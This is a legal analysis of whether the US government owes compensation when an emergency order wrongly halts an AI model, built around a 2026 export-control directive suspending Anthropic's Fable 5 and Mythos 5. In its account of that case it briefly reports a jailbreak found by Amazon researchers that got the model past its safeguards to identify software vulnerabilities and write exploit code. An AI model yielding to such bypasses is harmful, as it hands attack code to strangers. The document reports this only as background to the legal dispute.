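# Compensation and government liability for mistaken emergency AI halt orders

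## What an emergency halt order is, and what makes one mistaken

An emergency halt order is a government order to stop training, deploying or using an AI model, which the developer must obey before it gets a hearing. Some of these orders will mistakenly stop a safe model, and the developer will lose days or months of revenue. In the United States, whether the government owes the developer anything for that loss depends mostly on law that long predates AI. That law covers when a person may sue the government for money, when the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and when Congress has chosen to pay without being required to.

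Officials issue an emergency halt order before holding a hearing because people could otherwise keep using the model while the developer contests the evidence. If strangers can use a model to break into computer networks, or if thieves are copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a month of argument may allow harm that no later ruling can undo. American law has long allowed officials to act before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that let city inspectors seize and destroy food they judged putrid without hearing the owner first, because the owner could have a hearing afterwards. But an official who acts on a first report, without the other side's answer, will be wrong more often than one who waits.

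### The June 2026 directive

The first leading AI model whose release the US government stepped in to limit was made by Anthropic. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying system. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

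Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of what happened next differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday, June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

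Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic came at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its story ran in NewsTimes as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a license before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

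Formally, the order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for some export. It worked as a halt because export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The restriction even covered the company's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. A government lawyer resisting a claim for money would probably start from the difference between the license requirement Lutnick imposed and the full shutdown Anthropic carried out to comply. Commerce used export law because it had no statute written for halting AI models, a gap that bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are meant to fill.

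Anthropic complied and objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

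The government explained its reasons later and piecemeal. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials then acted reluctantly. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

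On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and users regained access to both models on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding work than before. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which relied on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that hostile actors obtain them.

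The word "now" helps Commerce because it fits an account in which the danger was real on June 12 and Anthropic then fixed it. Anthropic says the bypass never exposed anything dangerous and the new classifier was a concession. The withdrawal is consistent with both accounts, so whether the order was a mistake remains in dispute.

### Four kinds of mistake

Part of the trouble is that "mistake" can mean several things here, and the law on payment treats them very differently.

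An order is unlawful if the official had no legal power to make it or skipped a step the law requires. For example, an agency with power over exported model weights might order a company to shut down a chatbot that sends no weights anywhere.

That example is close to the critics' reading of the June letter. A user who types a prompt into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this matters because the rule on foreigners inside the United States covers a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. The essay also notes that one of the two provisions in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, whereas the order reached foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to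 Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that Congress is considering a bill to extend control to remote access, which suggests that the power does not already exist.

Commerce can reply that rivals can imitate a model by training on large numbers of its answers, so access may leak the technology itself. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to build a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The critics have the stronger published arguments, mainly because Commerce would have to argue against its own past opinions. Their complaint about the missing consultation is weaker. Kessler conceded that other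 departments did not review the letter before it went out, but said that letters of this type do not require such a review. If that is right, Commerce skipped no required step.

An unreasonable order is one that the official had the power to issue but that the evidence available at the time did not support. For example, a regulator might halt a model as a bioweapons risk based on one anonymous screenshot that nobody tried to reproduce.

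According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

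The order should be judged, though, by the evidence officials had on June 12, which Commerce did not set out in its letter. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic denied that the White House had ever raised it with the company. Kessler told Congress that assessing models is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside Commerce. Anthropic reports that researchers from the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the center held that view of the old safeguards on June 12, the order is hard to defend on the bypass alone, but the center may have formed that view only in the weeks afterwards.

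An excessive order responds to a real danger but stops more than it needs to, or lasts too long. Suppose a model's coding tool writes working attack code, and the regulator shuts down the whole model, including the part that hospitals use to transcribe notes.

Even someone who takes the Amazon report seriously could put the June letter in this class. The bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, yet the order also covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was open only to chosen partners. The order also treated a Canadian engineer the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any standard process or proportionate remedy, which leaves the government with blunt tools, and says the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The government says it tried the narrower remedy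 first and Amodei turned it down. There may also have been a separate worry about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users that officials had already approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of ties to China. If that was the real ground for covering Mythos, evidence about the jailbreak bears only on the order's coverage of Fable. When an order gives no reasons, nobody can check whether its grounds justify it.

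An order is reasonable but wrong if the evidence at the time justified it but the danger later proved not to exist. For example, a government laboratory runs a careful test in which a model gives what look like working instructions for a nerve agent, and two months later chemists establish that the instructions fail.

The June order belongs here if officials had a credible report from a major technology company, could not tell in a day whether the bypass was narrow or broad, and chose not to take the risk. Even competent regulators would make mistakes of this kind, and they are the hardest to know how to handle because nobody behaved badly but the developer still lost money.

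### A running example

The June case is a poor test of the law on compensation because the two sides disagree about whether anything went wrong. A hypothetical case without that dispute is more useful.

A developer's newest model earns $60 million a day. A regulator with clear legal power to do so halts it on a finding of imminent danger. The halt lasts 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June outage. Investigators then trace the finding to a faulty test, and the regulator lifts the order. The model was safe throughout, and the developer has gone without $2.7 billion in revenue. (Revenue is not the same as loss, since a model that is switched off also costs less to run.)

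In the basic version, nobody could have spotted the fault in the test when the regulator acted, so the order was reasonable but wrong. Small changes to the facts would put it in a different category. If an engineer at the testing laboratory warned on the first day that the test software was scoring refusals as successes, and the official signed anyway, the order was unreasonable. If the statute required a written finding from the head of the agency and nobody wrote one, the order was unlawful, however good the evidence. If the test was right about one feature and wrong about everything else, the order was excessive.

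A reasonable order can also become unreasonable while it is in force. If the laboratory finds its error on day 10 and the regulator does not act until day 45, the halt was reasonable for the first ten days and unreasonable for the next 35, which account for $2.1 billion of the lost revenue.

### Setting an order aside, and paying for it

A developer subject to a mistaken halt order can ask a court to set the order aside, which ends its legal force and lets the developer switch the model back on. The developer can also seek money for what it has already lost, but getting the order set aside does not by itself entitle it to that money.

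One Fable 5 customer with staff in Canada asked a federal court on June 23 to set the Commerce letter aside, and a week later Commerce withdrew the controls itself. The usual problem with this remedy is that an emergency order can end before a judge rules on it. In the running example, a court that set the order aside on day 20 would be moving fast. Its ruling would save the developer 25 days, or $1.5 billion in revenue, but would not recover the $1.2 billion already lost. Export orders are also harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the June letter, exempts most action under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. A challenger has to argue that Commerce went beyond its powers or breached the Constitution. Even under the ordinary rules, a reasonable but wrong order would normally survive, since judges ask whether the official had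 grounds at the time.

Anthropic asked for neither in its two public statements on the affair. It complied, negotiated and got its models back. A company that also wanted compensation would have three ways to seek it.

The first is a damages suit, in which the developer claims that officials wronged it and seeks money for the resulting loss. Under sovereign immunity, a government can be sued for money only where it has consented by law. The second is a takings claim, which does not need to allege wrongdoing. The developer argues that the government took its private property for the public's benefit, and that the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation even if the government had a good reason. The third is a claim under a statute in which the legislature has decided in advance to compensate people for losses caused by a certain type of order, usually without requiring them to prove fault.

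How a developer can seek relief depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Most damages suits center on carelessness, which is irrelevant to a takings claim. Proof that the official had no power to issue the order helps a developer get it set aside, but can defeat the same developer's takings claim. In the basic version of the running example, the regulator had the power and used it carefully, so there is almost no basis for a damages suit, and the developer could recover part of the $2.7 billion only through the Takings Clause or from Congress.

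## Suing for damages: sovereign immunity and its exceptions

A developer harmed by a mistaken halt order can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has consented, and that consent is limited. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court cancel an agency's order but not award damages for it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows damages, but its exceptions cover most of what a regulator does in an emergency.

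### Why cancelling an order brings no money

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the general statute for challenging federal agencies in court. It requires judges to set aside an order that breaks the law, or that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which roughly means the agency had no reasoned basis for it. Until 1976 agencies could often defeat such a suit by pleading sovereign immunity. Congress then removed that defense, but only for suits seeking "relief other than money damages". A judge who finds a halt order unlawful can therefore cancel it and forbid officials to repeat it, but cannot make the agency pay for the days the model was off.

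Some claims for money can proceed under the APA. In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), the Supreme Court let a state use the APA to recover Medicaid payments that the federal government had withheld, because the state sought a sum that a statute entitled it to, not compensation for a loss. On that reasoning, a developer that had paid a penalty under an unlawful halt order might get the penalty back. The same reasoning would not cover subscription fees the developer never collected, because the government neither held nor owed that money.

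### What a damages claim needs

People seeking damages for a wrong by a federal official usually have to use the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) of 1946. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim compensation. The developer must first send the agency a written claim for a definite sum within two years, and can sue once the agency denies the claim or six months pass without a decision. This step can be a formality. *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay* reports that Chilean fruit growers filed 2,400 separate claims with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which took the full six months and denied them all. If the case reaches trial, a judge hears it without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

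The developer has to show that a federal employee acted negligently or wrongfully on the job. Independent contractors do not count as employees, so if the agency had hired a private laboratory to run the faulty test in the running example, the government would normally not be liable for the laboratory's negligence.

The developer must also show that a private person who did the same thing would be liable under the law of the state where it happened. The comparison need not be exact. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark and a tow ran aground. The Supreme Court allowed the suit because anyone who leads others to rely on a warning light must take care to keep it lit.

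Halt orders are harder to match to private conduct, because no private person can order a company to switch off its product. The nearest equivalent is perhaps a private safety laboratory that carelessly fails a good product, so that shops stop selling it. Even then, the developer would face a rule, which most states follow in some form, that a careless person does not have to pay for purely financial loss, such as lost subscriptions, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A constitutional violation is not in itself a ground for suing under the FTCA either, because the Supreme Court held in *FDIC v. Meyer* (1994) that the claim has to come from state law.

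A developer that gets this far still has to avoid a list of claims for which Congress kept the government immune.

One item covers losses from "the imposition or establishment of a quarantine". A government lawyer might argue that cutting a dangerous model off from its users is a quarantine. The word ordinarily concerns disease, so a court would have to stretch its meaning to agree, but an AI bill that called a halt a "quarantine" would give the government a much better argument.

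The Federal Tort Claims Act also bars claims arising from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied this exception to a home buyer who had relied on a careless federal appraisal, even though the buyer had sued for negligence. The government could raise the same objection against a developer that blames a halt on a false laboratory report. The developer could reply that only the official relied on the report.

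Interference with contract is probably the worst of these for a developer. In the running example, most of the developer's $2.7 billion in lost revenue would have come through customer contracts that the halt stopped it from performing.

The due care exception also covers employees who carefully carry out a statute or regulation, even one later found invalid. If a court struck down an AI halt statute, the government would not be liable for the actions of officials who had carefully followed it.

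### The discretionary function exception

The exception that decides most cases against regulators bars claims based on the exercise of a "discretionary function", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The Supreme Court set out the test for it in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family argued that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules required, and had then released a batch that did not meet the standards.

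A court first asks whether the official had a choice. If a federal statute, regulation or policy required a specific course of action, the official had no choice and the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether it was a judgment based on social, economic or political policy. The Berkovitz family's suit could proceed because an official who must have certain data before granting a license has no discretion to grant it without them.

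*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) made the test much harder for plaintiffs. Thomas Gaubert sought $100 million after federal regulators became involved in running the Texas savings and loan he had chaired, which became insolvent. The Supreme Court held that even day-to-day management decisions can be policy judgments, and that the test is whether a decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", regardless of what the official actually thought. Where a regulation leaves room for choice, courts presume that policy guided the choice. A developer therefore cannot overcome immunity by proving that the official signed the halt order in a panic, without weighing any policy considerations.

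The Supreme Court's latest major ruling on the FTCA concerned an FBI raid on the wrong family's house. The lower court had accepted a defense under the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States*, the defense protected federal actions that furthered federal policy and complied with federal law. All nine justices rejected it on June 12, 2025. The defense would have suited halt orders well, so the ruling removes an obstacle to suits over mistaken ones.

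Congress lets people sue the federal government over six intentional torts, such as assault and false arrest, when federal law enforcement officers commit them. Interference with contract is not one of the six. SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States* reports the Supreme Court's holding that this permission overrides only the exception for intentional torts and leaves the discretionary function exception in place. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether a mistaken raid counts as a discretionary function.

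### Grapes and tomatoes

No court has yet ruled on a damages claim for a mistaken AI halt, but two courts have ruled in closely similar cases about mistaken food scares.

On March 2, 1989, an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Chile that someone would inject fruit bound for the United States with cyanide. The FDA held incoming fruit over a weekend, found nothing, and called the threat a hoax. Then a second caller said it had already happened. Inspectors searching a ship in Philadelphia found grapes with white rings, two of them apparently punctured. The FDA's Philadelphia laboratory mashed the punctured grapes, and three tests showed cyanide. Its Cincinnati laboratory tested the leftover pulp and a third grape and could not confirm the result. In the early hours of March 13, the FDA commissioner, who knew both laboratories' results, barred all Chilean fruit and had grocers clear it from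 their shelves.

The ban ended on March 17. According to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Days, Hunger and colleagues, 1995), growers, shippers and importers claimed more than $210 million in damages. They deliberately blamed the Philadelphia technicians rather than the commissioner's decision. The technicians had used up both grapes, leaving nothing to retest, and had not taken notes as they worked. The plaintiffs said a laboratory manual prohibited both practices.

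The growers lost by seven votes to six. Writing for the majority in *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States of America*, Judge Stapleton (1995) reasoned that it was the commissioner's decision that had injured the growers, however they framed the complaint. The commissioner had to decide whether conflicting evidence was good enough to act on that night or wait for more, and Stapleton regarded that as a policy question of the kind the exception protects. Judge Roth, writing for the six dissenters, thought that testing a grape for cyanide was a scientific task that involved no policy, and that once the FDA had chosen to test, it had to test with care, just as the Coast Guard had to take care with its lighthouse.

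The court dismissed the case before trial, assuming that the plaintiffs' facts were true, so carelessness was never proven. *Food Tampering* (1990), a review of the episode by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the FDA had used proper methods, although the cyanide it detected was not enough by itself to make anyone ill. The order may well have been reasonable, but that did not matter under the majority's approach.

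The tomato case began with an outbreak of a rare salmonella strain in 2008. Investigators interviewed patients and found a strong statistical link to raw tomatoes, and on June 7 the FDA warned consumers nationwide against certain kinds. About a month later, investigators traced the bacteria to jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico. South Carolina had been on the FDA's list of places whose tomatoes were not under suspicion, but news reports left the list out. Seaside Farm, a South Carolina grower with a crop to sell, sued for $15,036,293.95.

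Seaside had a better chance than the Chileans of finding a broken rule, because the trial judge gave it three years and the government handed over more than 25,000 pages. It found FDA manuals with standard procedures and "essential steps" for emergencies. Judge Wilkinson (2016), in *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America*, was not persuaded. The manuals mostly described what staff "may" or "should" do, and the emergency plan included a warning that every emergency is different. Wilkinson also doubted that an internal manual could take away discretion that Congress had granted by statute. The three judges called the timing and content of contamination warnings a "prototypical discretionary function". Seaside's lawyers, Speights and Solomons (2017), asked the Supreme Court to hold that the exception does not cover careless execution of a decision or a failure to follow the agency's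 own policies. The Court declined to hear the case, as it had with the grape case.

Unlike a warning, an emergency halt order prohibits conduct. That difference matters a great deal for a takings claim but hardly at all here, because the exception protects the judgment behind either one.

### The four kinds of mistake

Suppose Congress passes an AI halt statute and the developer in the running example sues under the FTCA.

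In the basic case, the halt order was reasonable but mistaken. Nobody was careless, so a negligence claim fails even if no exception to the government's waiver of immunity applies.

The exception applies even in the unreasonable version, where the official signed despite the engineer's warning about the test software. The official was choosing between conflicting reports about a danger, as the FDA commissioner did, and the exception protects even an abuse of that choice. It also covers the 35 days the halt continued after the laboratory found its error, unless Congress had set a deadline. If the statute required the regulator to lift a halt within 48 hours of losing its evidence, keeping the model off for longer would not be a protected choice.

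The developer could try the Chilean growers' approach and blame the laboratory. It would do best under a statute with an automatic trigger, an opening that Roth's dissent points to. Imagine that Congress requires the regulator to halt any model that scores above a fixed limit on a named test. A federal technician then misreads the results, and the halt follows with no decision in between. The official who signs is safe under the due care exception. The technician has exercised neither due care nor policy judgment, so neither exception covers the mistake. Legislators may like automatic triggers because they are quick and hard to lobby against, but such triggers would also expose the government to more suits. (The developer would still have to get past the rule on financial loss and the exceptions for misrepresentation and contracts.)

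An overly broad halt order is somewhat like the tomato warning. Seaside complained that the FDA had warned too broadly and failed to make clear which tomatoes were safe, but the court treated the warning's breadth as part of the agency's judgment. A regulator that shut down a whole model because one feature was dangerous would have the same defense. A duty to choose the least restrictive measure would probably not change much, because deciding which measure is least restrictive also takes judgment.

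The discretionary function exception does not bar a developer's suit over an unlawful order. Stapleton limited the protection to an official "legally authorized" to make the decision, so it does not cover an official who acts with no power at all or one who skips a mandatory step. The missing written finding in the running example is like the skipped step in *Berkovitz*, because the head of the agency had no choice about making the finding.

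Yet the developer may still have no valid claim. The FTCA requires a tort under state law, and no state makes it a tort for a private person to leave out a written finding of danger, because private people have no duty to write one. The developer could recast the omission as negligence or call the order a wrongful disruption of its contracts, but the first claim would face the rule on financial loss and the second would face the contract exception. Causation would also be hard to prove if the evidence was good, because the head of the agency would presumably have signed the finding and the model would have been off for the same 45 days.

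### Suing the official or the state

The FTCA and its exceptions also apply if a developer sues the person who signed the order for an ordinary tort, as long as that person was acting as part of their job. Since 1988, federal law has made the United States the defendant in place of the employee in these cases.

In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents for damages over an unconstitutional search, but it has since all but closed that route. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper on the Canadian border claimed that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and, when he complained, retaliated by prompting a tax audit. The Court refused to allow damages for either. It held that judges should not create such a remedy if there is any reason to think that Congress might be better placed to weigh it, and a dispute over AI and national security would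 offer many such reasons. Even where such suits survive, ACLU of D.C.'s *Martin v. United States* notes, officials are liable only if they violated "clearly established" law. Courts have clearly established little about halting AI models, and no individual official could pay $2.7 billion.

The rules differ slightly when a state issues the halt order. Federal courts can order state officials to stop breaking federal law, but under *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974) they cannot order the state treasury to pay for past losses. However, a federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials personally for constitutional violations. A developer halted by a state regulator therefore has a claim that one halted by a federal regulator lacks, though it must still meet the "clearly established" requirement. States also allow some tort suits in their own courts, usually with an exception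 much like the federal one. California, for example, keeps its public bodies immune for officials' discretionary decisions.

Legal fees are the one cost that a successful challenger can sometimes recover. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, a party that beats the federal government in a case such as an APA challenge can claim its lawyers' fees unless the government's position was "substantially justified". A company qualifies only if it had a net worth of no more than $7 million and no more than 500 employees when it sued. The provision also excludes tort cases and caps the hourly rate far below what big firms charge. A start-up that offers a small model might qualify. A company earning $60 million a day would have to rely on another part of the Act, which has no size limit but in practice requires something like proof that the government acted in bad faith.

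### Anthropic's suits over the supply-chain label

A 2026 legal dispute involving Anthropic, separate from the June directive, shows how little money a company can recover even when it wins on the law. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

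In its March 9 complaint, Anthropic (2026) asked a federal court in California to declare these actions unlawful, cancel them and forbid officials to enforce them. It also asked for costs and for lawyers' fees "as appropriate". It did not ask for damages, although it expected the restrictions, if they stood, to cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

The company won on almost every legal issue. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated August 27, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, exceeded its authority under the procurement statute and given reasons that looked like a pretext. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors under the statute, which requires a written determination that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

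Anthropic would have had trouble finding a tort that could turn those findings into damages. The findings would have helped it against the discretionary function exception, since officials had no choice about the required steps, and most federal appeals courts hold that nobody has discretion to violate the Constitution. But retaliation for speech is a constitutional wrong, which under *Meyer* cannot support an FTCA claim, and in *Egbert* the Supreme Court refused damages against an individual official for this type of retaliation. Anthropic could also have claimed that officials drove away its customers, but that is interference with contract, which the FTCA excludes. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already switched to a rival's model for its work with the FDA, and the August ruling would not bring Anthropic that income. Anthropic might have sued on its own government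 contracts, but agencies can generally end those for convenience at limited cost.

A second designation, under a different statute, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic did much worse. Judges usually refuse to suspend an order before a full ruling if money could repair the harm later. Mondaq's *Two Courts Two Postures* explains that the judges accepted Anthropic's financial losses as irreparable because it could never collect damages from the government. Immunity can therefore make it easier for a halted developer to get an order suspended early.

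It did not help Anthropic enough. In its April 8 order, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, and left the designation in force (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). It upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published in November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case. Even a complete win there would only cancel the label.

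### Should the government be immune?

The usual defense of immunity is that Congress gave these decisions to officials who answer to voters, and a damages trial would let a judge remake them with hindsight. Stapleton added that to find out whether a bad test caused a ban, a court would have to reconstruct what the commissioner knew and would have done with better data. That would mean questioning the agency's most senior people at length, with almost unlimited losses at stake. Officials who expected this would be tempted to wait for more evidence before acting. The tomato case supports him at least on the burden, since it took three years and 25,000 pages just to settle whether the court could hear it.

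As an objection to courts examining policy, though, this argument would also rule out review under the APA, where judges already examine emergency decisions. Lin wrote 59 pages on Hegseth's decision, including on whether the stated reasons were the real ones. If that review is acceptable, the objection to damages must be about their cost or how that cost would affect officials, and those claims are harder to make and need evidence. Roth answered Stapleton that any fear of liability would properly affect how carefully laboratories run their tests.

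The main case against immunity is that it leaves a few companies to pay for precautions that benefit the public. Everyone who eats fruit gained from the FDA's caution in 1989, but growers who had poisoned nothing paid for it. Reason's *Tomato Growers Lose Millions Thanks to False FDA Warning* makes the same complaint about 2008, when the government's tomato theory proved wrong and the growers bore the loss. An AI halt could concentrate the cost even more, by putting all of it on one company. The objection is serious, but reforming tort law would only partly meet it. Even if Congress abolished every exception in the FTCA, the developer in the basic version of the running example would still recover nothing, because nobody had been careless.

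## What the Takings Clause requires: property, compulsion and lawful authority

A takings claim does not require carelessness, so a developer would naturally try one if a careful official halted it by mistake. The Fifth Amendment says "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". The Supreme Court explained in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that this stops the government from making a few people bear costs that in fairness the whole public should bear. The Chilean fruit growers had much the same complaint. Before a court considers how badly a halt hurt the developer, though, it must find that the developer owned something the clause protects, that the government made it stop, and that the halt was an authorized act of government.

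### Where the claim goes

The Tucker Act of 1887 is the consent that makes such a suit possible. It sends claims above $10,000 that rest on the Constitution to the US Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington where a judge sits without a jury. That court can award money but generally cannot cancel an order. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit, which therefore makes most of the law on takings by the federal government. (Claims against a state usually go to that state's own courts.)

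The developer has six years to file, but another statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the same owner has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court applied that bar even though the two suits sought different relief. A developer that first asks a district court to set the halt aside may therefore have to finish that case before it can ask for money.

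### Are model weights property?

A developer owns its computers, but a halt on one model leaves it free to run something else on them, and the value is in the model's weights. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* why trade secret law is usually the only legal protection for weights. Copyright requires a human author, and weights come from a mathematical training process. A patent requires a specific invention, but most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing and accumulated know-how. A trade secret can be any information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as its owner guards it.

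In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its test data to register pesticides, and the agency could use the data to approve rivals' products and could publish some of it. The result depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. The statute guaranteed secrecy for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Congress changed the terms in 1978, and Monsanto had no claim for later data because it knew the new terms and applied anyway.

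The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because its owner can exclude others, which is why disclosure destroys it. A halt order discloses nothing, so on day 45 of the running example the weights are still secret, but the developer has lost 45 days of using them. The later cases that Musser describes are also about disclosure. One concerned tobacco formulas, and in another xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block that law in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. Whether a ban on using a trade secret can be a taking is largely an open question. A developer that has published its weights has an even weaker claim because its weights are no longer secret, and it would have to base its claim on something else, such as its hosted service.

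*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gives developers limited support. A federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one season and 30% in the next, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, and that the rule against seizing property without payment covers goods as well as land. But the justices accepted that the government could have limited the growers' sales instead, at the same cost to them, without physically taking anything. An ordinary halt is a similar limit on what developers can do with their property. *Horne* would fit better if the regulator demanded a copy of the weights and kept running the model for its own purposes while nobody else could.

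The government can also argue that a halt withdraws a permission and leaves the property alone. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), an importer held federal permits to bring in foreign semiautomatic rifles. In 1989 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms suspended and then revoked the permits, having decided that the rifles were unsuitable for sport. The Federal Circuit held that the importer had lost nothing it owned, because it still had its rifles and its hope of selling them in the United States had always depended on the permits. In *Air Pegasus of D.C. v. United States* (2005), a company that ran a heliport in Washington sued over federal rules that kept its customers' helicopters out of the surrounding airspace after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The company lost because nobody has a property right to fly through public airspace.

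The June letter to Anthropic is fairly close to *Mitchell Arms*, because Commerce acted through export controls and courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A halt on domestic use is different. Congress has not made companies get a license before releasing a model at home, so the developer in the running example was using its own property without anyone's leave. Heavy regulation does not by itself change that. In *Maritrans v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit accepted that an owner's oil barges were property although federal law regulated them closely. (The owner lost anyway, because the new rules had not cost it enough.)

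### What licensing would do to the claim

Licensing would make *Mitchell Arms* relevant to domestic models as well. If Congress required a federal license for every powerful model and let the regulator suspend it whenever it suspected danger, every developer would know those terms before training its next model. Monsanto likewise knew the terms when it submitted pesticide data after 1978. Congress could also declare that a license confers no ownership, as it did for broadcast licenses in 1934.

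Musser similarly advises regulators that if developers must submit secrets to get a license, the statute should not promise to keep those secrets confidential. Some scholars object that the government may not require anyone to give up a constitutional right to get a license, and *Horne* partly supports them. The government argued in that case that the growers had chosen to enter the raisin market. The Court answered that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products.

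A court would therefore have to decide whether a powerful AI model is more like a pesticide or a box of raisins. If Congress licensed only models above some threshold of danger, it would in effect be treating them like pesticides, and judges would probably go along. The developer would still own its weights but would have a weak claim to run them without interruption. Companies that want licensing for other reasons, such as certainty or public trust, would be giving up a stronger claim.

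### Orders, warnings and requests

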